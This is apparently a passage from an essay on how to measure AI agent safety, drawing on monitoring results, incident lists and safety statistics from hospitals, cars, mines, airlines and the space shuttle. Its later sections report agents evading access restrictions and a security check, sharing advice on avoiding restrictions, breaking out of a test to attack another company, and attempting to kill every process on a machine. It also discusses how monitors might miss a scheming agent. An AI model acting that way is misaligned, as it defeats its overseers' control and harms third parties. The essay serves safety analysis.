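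The study does not report the finished judge's sensitivity or specificity, so we can't correct the 1.9%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true rate would be about 3%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it would be about 1%. If the specificity were only 98.1%, false alarms alone could produce a flagged rate of 1.9% with no real cases, but this is hard to believe because the researchers read many of the flagged transcripts and describe several convincing cases. Readers can therefore accept that severe cases occur in ordinary use and still doubt that the rate is 1.9% rather than 1% or 3%.

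The sample also may not represent other deployments. The public dataset, *SWE-chat*, contains 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 agent actions, all from open-source developers with public repositories. Programmers at a bank or a hospital may give agents different work and different rules. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened monitoring in the sample. The researchers suspect this was because the user's projects had more explicit review rules for agents to break.

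Many other sessions had no review or monitoring for an agent to weaken, so that violation could not occur in them. If only a third of the sessions had such a check, the rate among those would be about 5.7%. A company that requires a review of every change would probably see a rate closer to that of the sessions with checks than to the overall 1.9%.

### What OpenAI's zero supports

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from the system that monitors coding agents used by its own staff. According to IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

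The 1,000 alerts can't be turned into a violation rate. The published number includes both staged and real misbehaviour, and "tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million.

The zero is easier to interpret, because its meaning depends mostly on one unknown, the monitor's sensitivity to the most serious violations. By the rule of three, a record with no alerts is compatible with an average of up to 3 alerts in the same amount of traffic. The upper bound on the average number of violations is therefore 3 divided by the sensitivity. The last column below assumes 20 million independent trajectories:

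| Sensitivity to the most serious violations | Upper bound on the average number of violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.15 per million |
| 50% | 6 | 0.3 per million |
| 10% | 30 | 1.5 per million |
| 1% | 300 | 15 per million |

The record supports a very low rate of detectable scheming in this traffic if the monitor's sensitivity is 10% or more. It is not evidence of a low rate if sensitivity is close to zero, because a monitor that never gave its highest rating would have produced the same result. The monitor raised no false alarms at that level in tens of millions of trajectories, which suggests a strict threshold, and strict thresholds usually reduce sensitivity.

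As one piece of evidence about sensitivity, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. If there had been 10 such reports, flagging all 10 would put the sensitivity above 74% with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of incident that employees notice. A competently scheming agent would try not to be noticed, so its behaviour would be missing from the employees' reports and might be missing from the monitor's alerts too.

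Using an AI model to monitor similar models is also a problem. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models, and a model inclined to scheme might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system has replied that the company also uses other monitors, including older models. He has also argued that the agents' written reasoning is currently easy to read, so a monitor should be able to see an agent planning to evade it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on agents continuing to reveal their plans in writing. Staged attacks by people trying to defeat the monitor would be better evidence of its sensitivity, if OpenAI reported the share it caught at each level of severity.

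The zero also covers only OpenAI employees' internal use of coding agents, not use by customers or ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of this internal traffic escaped monitoring, mainly from unusual or local set-ups. But 0.1% of 20 million trajectories is still 20,000, and agents in unusual set-ups may be the ones with unusual access. The record ended before the incidents that OpenAI disclosed from July 2026 onward.

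### Why blocks are not violations

Some companies report how many requests or actions their safeguards blocked, because the safeguards count them automatically. A block rate differs from a violation rate. It depends on what users ask for, how broad the operator's rules are, and how accurate the safeguard is. It also omits the violations the safeguard missed, which matter most.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It checks each request before the agent sees it and each response before the user does. Operators can set it to block harmless requests unrelated to the agent's job, such as a request for medical advice sent to a ride-booking assistant. Such a block does not necessarily mean the agent misbehaved, since the agent may never have seen the request.

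On the company's benchmark, the filter wrongly approved 4.7% of the interactions that it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose AI filter. Suppose an operator with 10,000 interactions a month that should be blocked switches from the general filter to the new one, and the benchmark results carry over. Correct blocks rise from 7,500 to 9,530, and unwanted interactions that get through fall from 2,500 to 470. Anyone who treated blocks as violations would see a 27% increase and conclude that safety had got worse.

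It is just as easy to mistake a fall in blocks for an improvement in safety. If attackers discover a wording that the filter doesn't recognise, blocks fall while successful attacks rise. An operator can tell these cases apart by auditing approved requests, just as a developer audits unflagged sessions. Uber's team also ran the filter in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without enforcing them. They used the results to refine the list of permitted requests, but such a trial can also show what the agent does with a request that the filter would have stopped. Sometimes the agent will refuse the request on its own, so blocking it would not have prevented a violation.

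### Incidents without a denominator

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs. What they have instead are reported incidents, which have a numerator but no denominator, because nobody knows how many sessions produced them. The numerator is also incomplete:

reported incidents = violations × share that someone notices × share that someone discloses × share that the list's rules include

A change in any of these shares will change the count. Suppose one developer discloses 18 of the 20 serious violations its agents cause in a year, while a rival discloses 10 of 200. A reader who counts disclosed violations will think the first developer's agents are less safe.

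METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. The list mostly reflects which companies describe their incidents in enough detail to include, so we can't conclude from it that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other developers' agents never misbehave.

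Even the company responsible may not know about an incident until it looks for one. Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing old transcripts, not through complaints from the organisations affected. Anthropic began that review only after OpenAI disclosed an incident. The review raised the number of known break-ins from none to six, although the models had done nothing new. A jump in reported incidents across an industry may likewise mean that one company's disclosure prompted others to search.

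The Agent Incident Ledger of October 2026 lists 59 incidents, of which a control caught 11. It is tempting to conclude that controls catch about 19% of incidents, but the share depends heavily on what becomes public. A company has little reason to announce an attempt that its safeguards stopped, while an incident that harmed a customer is hard to keep quiet. Suppose there were really 1,000 incidents. Two very different worlds would produce the same ledger:

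| | Controls catch 90% | Controls catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Caught incidents | 900 | 100 |
| Share of these that become public | 1.2% | 11% |
| Uncaught incidents | 100 | 900 |
| Share of these that become public | 48% | 5.3% |
| Ledger entries | 11 caught, 48 uncaught | 11 caught, 48 uncaught |

We can't tell from the incident ledger whether the controls are good or nearly useless without some outside evidence about how often companies disclose each kind of incident.

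Counts from different lists are not comparable either. The *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), maintained by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gives each event one permanent record and requires a supporting source with a quoted sentence. It includes events in which an agent was the target or did the damage, but excludes cases where a model only said something objectionable. These rules are sensible, but a list with different rules would have a different total even if its editors had read the same news.

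Incident lists are still useful for questions that don't need a denominator. A single well-documented incident proves that a type of failure can happen outside the laboratory. Many records also explain which safeguard was missing or why one failed, which helps other companies fix the same weakness. If the entries are genuine, the total is a lower bound on the number of incidents that meet the list's criteria. Trends are harder to interpret. If reported incidents double in a year while the use of agents grows tenfold, incidents per use have fallen by 80%, but only if people noticed and disclosed the same share of incidents in both years.

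### Do more reports mean worse care?

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Many ask staff to report anything that harmed a patient or could have done so. A hospital with many reports may be dangerous, or its staff may just be more willing to report. If one hospital has 1,000 incidents and its staff report 60% of them, it will have 600 reports. If another has 2,000 incidents and its staff report 20%, it will have only 400 reports and look safer, despite having twice as many incidents.

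*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) examined about 5.9 million reports from hospitals in England over roughly a decade. About 70% of the incidents caused no harm, and about 1% led to severe harm or death. It found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality. Hospitals with more reports tended to face fewer legal claims per bed, the opposite of what we would expect if reports mainly measured bad care.

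Reporting was somewhat more common where staff said in surveys that the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what it had done in response, so reporting rates seem to depend at least partly on how a hospital treats the people who report. The study gives a regulator little reason to rank hospitals by their number of reports. It doesn't prove that more reports mean better care, though. Mortality is a crude measure of safety, because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness, and hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths.

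The same reasoning applies to AI developers who disclose incidents voluntarily. If regulators or journalists treated METR's list as a ranking, Anthropic could improve its position by publishing less, and the public would lose most of the list. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident and how much its systems are used.

### Crash rates with known miles

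Self-driving cars come close to meeting those conditions. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, knows how many miles its cars have driven. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, so reporting a serious crash isn't left to the judgement of the company or its passengers. A crash is also easier to recognise than a misleading email. The car's sensors record it, and another driver often has a reason to report it.

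Crash counts for human drivers are less complete than Waymo's. Drivers often settle minor crashes without calling the police, and NHTSA has estimated that police records omit about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Waymo must report many small collisions that a human driver would never report, so comparing its raw count with police records would make its cars look worse than they are.

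Researchers therefore adjust the human rate for injury crashes upward. Suppose police records show 2 injury crashes per million miles. If the records omit 32% of these crashes, the true rate is 2 divided by 0.68, or 2.9. A driverless fleet with 0.8 such crashes per million miles would have a rate 60% lower than the unadjusted figure and 73% lower than the adjusted one. If the police missed only 10%, the reduction would be 64%. The adjustment changes the size of the improvement but not its direction. This result is much more robust than the developer's estimated violation rate, which became negative after a tiny change in the assumed specificity. It is more robust because the adjustment is small compared with the gap between the human and driverless rates.

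In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities, using data up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. People almost always report crashes that severe, so under-reporting affects this result less than it affects results for minor injuries. But serious crashes are rare, so the estimate is based on very few events and has a wide confidence interval.

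The researchers work for Waymo, whose cars they assessed, which is a reason for caution. But outsiders can check much of the comparison, because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its 1,000 alerts in this way.

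## Do frequent minor violations predict rare severe ones?

In most safety records, including Waymo's, severe events are rare and minor ones are common enough to measure well. It would be convenient to use minor events as a proxy for severe ones, and many safety managers have assumed since the 1930s that they can.

If every severe violation starts as a minor one, then

severe rate = minor rate × escalation probability

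where the escalation probability is the chance that a minor violation becomes severe. A count of minor violations measures only the first factor.

Suppose that in every 10,000 sessions, a coding agent opens the wrong file by mistake 90 times and deliberately gets around an access control 10 times. The mistakes never lead to anything worse, but one in 100 of the circumventions ends in a serious data leak. The developer then eliminates 50 of the 90 mistakes:

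| | Minor violations per 10,000 sessions | Escalation probability | Leaks per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| After the fix | 50 | 0.2% | 10 |
| After the fix, with wider access for the agent | 50 | 0.4% | 20 |

The fix halves the minor violations but prevents no leaks. In the last row, the developer gives the agent wider access because the count is lower, and one circumvention in 50 now ends in a leak. The rate of severe violations has doubled even though the count of minor ones has halved, much as Leveson's thicker pressure tank burst less often but did more damage per year. If the developer had halved both kinds of minor violation and changed nothing else, leaks would also have halved.

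Minor violations are therefore a good guide to severe ones if the two share a cause and the escalation probability stays about the same. Even then, they are better for tracking changes in the rate of severe violations than for estimating the rate itself, because a developer can estimate the escalation probability only by observing severe violations. Suppose that two of 2,000 minor violations became severe. The estimated probability is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.36%. If the next version commits 1,000 minor violations in the same amount of use, and the escalation probability hasn't changed, severe violations are about half as common, but their rate is still uncertain by a factor of about 30.

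The formula also leaves out severe violations that don't begin as minor ones. If half of all severe violations are of this kind, eliminating every minor violation would only halve the severe rate.

### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim about minor and severe events comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he claimed that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn this ratio as a triangle ever since, with the major injury at the top.

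Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates two claims people make with the triangle. The descriptive claim is that less serious injuries are more frequent. The predictive claim is that a 20% cut in minor injuries will also cut major injuries by 20%. The predictive claim holds only if the escalation probability stays the same whichever injuries an employer prevents. Giving builders gloves, for example, could prevent a hundred cut fingers without preventing any falls from roofs.

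Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio, because the data from the roughly 50,000 incidents he analysed no longer exist (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). A safety consultant in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* objects that Heinrich relied on accident reports from supervisors, who had an interest in how an accident looked. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, makes the more damaging criticism that fatal and serious accidents often happen without any warning from minor ones.

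Yorio and Moore tested the idea on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines must report certain dangerous events, such as unplanned roof falls, even if they injure nobody. For each mine, the researchers compared the number of incidents in one year with the odds of at least one death the next year. The data included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year.

| One more of these in a year | Multiplies the odds of a fatal next year by | The same, adjusted for hours worked and the other incident types |
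|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The adjustment removes most of the association. A mine with more hours of work tends to have more incidents of every kind and more deaths, so a raw count of incidents partly measures the mine's size.

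Events without injury still had some predictive value after the adjustment, while most ordinary injuries had almost none, even though an injury seems closer to a death than a near miss does. About three quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from a mine's roof or face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events share more causes with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries do.

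Sorting injuries by the number of working days lost gave a more regular pattern. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no higher odds than mines that lost none.

The study found no fixed ratio between minor and severe events. Yorio and Moore calculate from the unadjusted figures that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, and 1.08 compounded over 25 near misses is already 6.8, so 25 would be enough. With the adjusted figures, it takes about 16. Safety managers should not apply an estimate that depends this much on the calculation to a particular workplace.

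Yorio and Moore also conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. Their data are better evidence that minor incidents predict deaths than that reducing them prevents deaths. Unstable rock can cause both harmless roof falls and deaths, so the number of roof falls may predict deaths well. But a mine that merely stopped reporting roof falls would lower its count without making the rock more stable.

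Other studies found no positive relationship. *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) compared accident rates in Finland from 1977 to 1991 and found that fatal and non-fatal accidents moved in opposite directions, significantly so in construction. It adds that figures for non-fatal accidents partly reflect how people report and record them. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data and found no discernible association between fatalities and the rate of recordable injuries, which American companies usually express per 200,000 hours worked.

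Chance is part of the reason that companies' injury rates aren't associated with their deaths. Hallowell and colleagues found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. Suppose a company's true rate is one recordable injury per 200,000 hours and its staff work a million hours a year. It will average five injuries a year, but it will have one or none in about 4% of years and ten or more in about 3%. A count that varies this much by chance can't predict deaths well, even if minor injuries and deaths have the same causes. The missing association is therefore a good reason not to rank companies by their injury rates, but it is weaker evidence that minor and fatal injuries have different causes.

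These results conflict less than they seem to. A total injury rate counts roof falls and cut fingers together, and cut fingers are so much more common that they make up most of the total, as the 90 harmless mistakes did in the coding example. Yorio and Moore counted some kinds of incident separately and found that the informative kinds were those that could plausibly have killed someone.

### Do airlines with more incidents kill more passengers?

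Airlines are a useful test because they record minor events carefully and almost never have fatal crashes. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration compared individual airlines by their accidents and incidents, including nonfatal ones. The argument for including nonfatal events was that luck often decides whether an event kills anyone, and that counting them gives a larger sample.

In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this argument on major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They measured each airline's risk by the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die:

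death risk per flight = sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each flight / number of flights

A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to the sum, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. They then calculated how strongly this risk correlated with each airline's rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures:

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
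| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more nonfatal events had slightly lower death risks, the opposite of what we would see if nonfatal events predicted deaths. Barnett (1997) points out in *Up Where We Belong* that leaving out trivial events makes the indicator worse, although we might expect it to make the indicator better.

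The pattern over time was similar. Barnett and Wang report that major US domestic airlines had twice as many recorded incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, but only a third of the death risk. Deaths per recorded event, adjusted for how full the planes were, therefore fell by a factor of about six. Airlines may have become better at surviving trouble or at reporting it, but the figures don't show which.

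There were few major airlines, and a correlation of −0.34 among, say, ten of them could easily arise by chance, so we shouldn't conclude that incidents make an airline safer. The differences between the four correlations are even less reliable.

A more serious limitation is that the death risks mostly reflected chance. From 1987 to 1996, the large established US airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights, or about one in 3 million. If every airline were equally safe, one with 5 million flights would still have a 19% chance of no fatal accidents in the decade and a 24% chance of three or more. Barnett and Wang report that USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other established airlines in that decade, but had been about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. They found no significant evidence that the airlines differed in safety.

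If the airlines were about equally safe, no indicator could have predicted which of them would have more deaths. The study is strong evidence against ranking airlines by their incident counts, but it doesn't show that incidents and crashes have unrelated causes. Barnett and Wang say that safety professionals must learn what they can from every incident. If an investigator finds a faulty valve after a harmless incident, the airline can replace that valve across its fleet, whether or not its incident count predicts deaths.

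### The Challenger O-rings

A safety manager who doubts that minor violations predict severe ones may make the opposite mistake of treating a long series of harmless violations as proof of a safety margin. The space shuttle Challenger is the standard example. It broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets and hot gas leaked through. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings or blown past them, which the design did not allow for.

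The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that management never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle until the problem was solved. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman wrote that officials took the success of earlier flights with eroded rings as evidence that it was safe to fly again.

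On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers use this term for a margin beyond what they expect. If a bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. The O-rings were not designed to erode either. Engineers did not understand why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so they could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

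NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its formula came from fitting a curve to data rather than from an understanding of the process. Some data points were twice as high as the curve. An error of that size would reduce a threefold margin to a factor of 1.5, which would have to cover every other uncertainty.

Estimating the escalation probability is another way to see the same mistake. Before the accident, engineers had examined the boosters from 23 flights and found heat damage to the O-rings in these joints on seven. Each of those seven flights was a trial of whether damage would lead to disaster. By the calculation used for any clean record, seven trials without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an escalation probability of up to 35%.

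Harmless violations provide some evidence of a safety margin. A thousand damaged flights without a disaster would have lowered the upper bound on the probability of disaster to 0.3%, but only for flights in similar conditions. Challenger's last launch was at 31°F (about −1°C), much colder than the previous low of 53°F.

In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the data from the 23 flights to estimate how temperature affected the O-rings. All four flights launched below 65°F had heat damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. From this relationship and an analysis of how damage could lead to failure, they estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced that probability to about 2%.

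The 13% estimate extends the pattern to a temperature 22 degrees below that of any previous launch, and the three statisticians already knew which part had failed and that the weather had been cold. But the strong effect of temperature was in the data before the launch. The minor damage was informative because it shared a cause with the disaster. Its relation to temperature was much more useful than its overall rate of seven flights in 23.

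Feynman found a similar habit in how NASA treated the shuttle's main engines, where it loosened its definition of failure as problems appeared. The aviation authorities counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA counted only a complete fracture, which reduced the number of engine failures to zero without making the blades any stronger. It also limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, the time at which inspectors had first found cracks, but some later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Feynman accepted that the new definition might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

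The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the engineers and managers analysed each new sign of damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and used that conclusion as the starting point for judging the next one. They did not knowingly break rules, but damage that would have alarmed them at the beginning eventually seemed normal to them.

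The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Investigators found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had usable images. NASA had come to treat the resulting damage mainly as a maintenance problem. Yet even 65 foam losses without a disaster are compatible with a probability of up to 4.5%, or about one in 22, that any given foam loss leads to one.

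### Small departures by AI agents

AI agents do not yet have a record like that of mines or airlines. A 2026 version of METR's collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries, all cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each incident on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

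Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task's bounds. Higher tiers cover agents that get around routine security or monitoring, and the highest tier covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier.

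Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. METR also marks the incidents that came closest to what an agent would need to start running without authorisation, but it thinks agents are far from able to keep running against a determined effort to stop them.

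We can't estimate the probability of escalation by dividing the number of severe incidents by the number of minor ones, even though these tiers may look like a new version of Heinrich's triangle. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they seemed interesting, and most of the others came from company documents that describe only some of what happened. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This collection will contain too few dull incidents, which makes escalation look more likely than it is, and it may also lack severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

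The scales are more useful than the totals. They measure what the agent did rather than what resulted, so they can separate a serious attempt that failed from a harmless slip. That distinction matters in cases like one from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in which an internal model tried to deal with stuck processes by stopping every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI rated the case as low-severity, but luck stopped the command more than any safeguard did.

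### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

The same document, dated 20 July, describes several other departures from instructions. The model could work on a problem for a very long time, and OpenAI had allowed limited internal use. During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and, after a security check blocked it, found a way around the check. OpenAI paused internal use, built tests from the failures, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads entire sessions. It then restored limited access.

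Other OpenAI agents had meanwhile been posting on a public German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 of these posts. The agents used the wiki to share answers to timed research tasks and advice on avoiding restrictions. OpenAI models also broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's August technical report dates that attack to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

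The order in which these events happened differs from the order in which the public learned of them:

| Date in 2026 | Event | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent first posts successfully on the wiki | 4 September |
| June | A wiki moderator starts deleting the posts; on 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network appear, and the editing stops the next day | 4 September |
| By early July | OpenAI pauses its long-running model, then restores limited access | 20 July |
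| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |

At the start of July, an outsider judging the risk of a serious incident would have had OpenAI's March figures, which showed about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level, but would not have known about the pause or the wiki. People inside OpenAI knew more. The company later said it had classed the wiki posts as a research matter rather than a security incident because they resembled misbehaviour it had already documented. As in Vaughan's account of NASA, familiarity seems to have made the behaviour less alarming. But how a company classifies an incident for disclosure doesn't show how worried its staff were, and OpenAI did take the long-running model out of use even though this hindered its own work.

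In order, the events look like a series of warnings before a disaster. The smaller violations and the attack may well share a cause, since in both, agents kept pursuing a goal after reaching a restriction that should have stopped them. Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this was the real problem and that OpenAI had mostly treated its symptoms. He doubted that the model had simply forgotten its instructions, and warned that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it patches incidents one by one.

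OpenAI had already addressed some of this, saying that improving a model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That statement covered the long-running model in internal use, so the attack, which began in a separate test, doesn't contradict it. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the model attempted such actions before and after the changes. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. This is evidence that fewer attempts would succeed, but it doesn't show that the model makes fewer attempts.

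The probability that an AI agent's minor violation leads to a severe one is unlikely to stay the same from model to model. OpenAI says that earlier models facing the same restrictions gave up without finding a way past them. Suppose an older model attempts to leave its permitted environment in 1% of sessions and succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000. A newer model attempts it half as often but succeeds in one attempt out of 50. A developer who counts only attempts would report a 50% improvement, even though successful escapes rose from 1 to 10 per 100,000 sessions.

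Even so, the sequence at OpenAI can't by itself show that minor violations predict severe ones. We are looking at it because it ended in a serious attack. To know whether the earlier departures were informative, we also need to know how often similar departures lead to nothing. Suppose that two of 20 AI systems eventually cause a severe incident, and that both had minor violations first. The table compares two possible histories for the other 18:

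| Systems with no severe incident that still had minor violations | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a severe incident, given minor violations |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 18 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| 3 of 18 | 6 | 40% |

Without any information about minor violations, the chance of a severe one is 10%. Seeing minor violations barely changes that estimate in the first row but quadruples it in the second. The two systems that failed have the same history in both rows, so we can't learn which row applies by studying them more closely.

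The first row is probably closer to the truth if we ask only whether a system has ever had a minor violation. METR's collection includes departures by several models from more than one company, and the study of coding agents found departures in ordinary work. The Challenger record has the same difficulty, since the cracked turbine blades were also a warning but never destroyed a shuttle. How often and how far a system violates a constraint may distinguish dangerous systems better than whether it has ever violated one.

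To find out, researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing which ones will have severe incidents. They could run many models on the same tasks, score every violation on fixed scales such as METR's, and publish predictions of which models will have the highest rates of severe incidents per session in later use. They would also need to follow the models with few minor violations just as closely, since a severe incident from one would count against the prediction. With only two severe incidents among 20 systems, the result would still be very uncertain, so several developers would probably have to pool their records.
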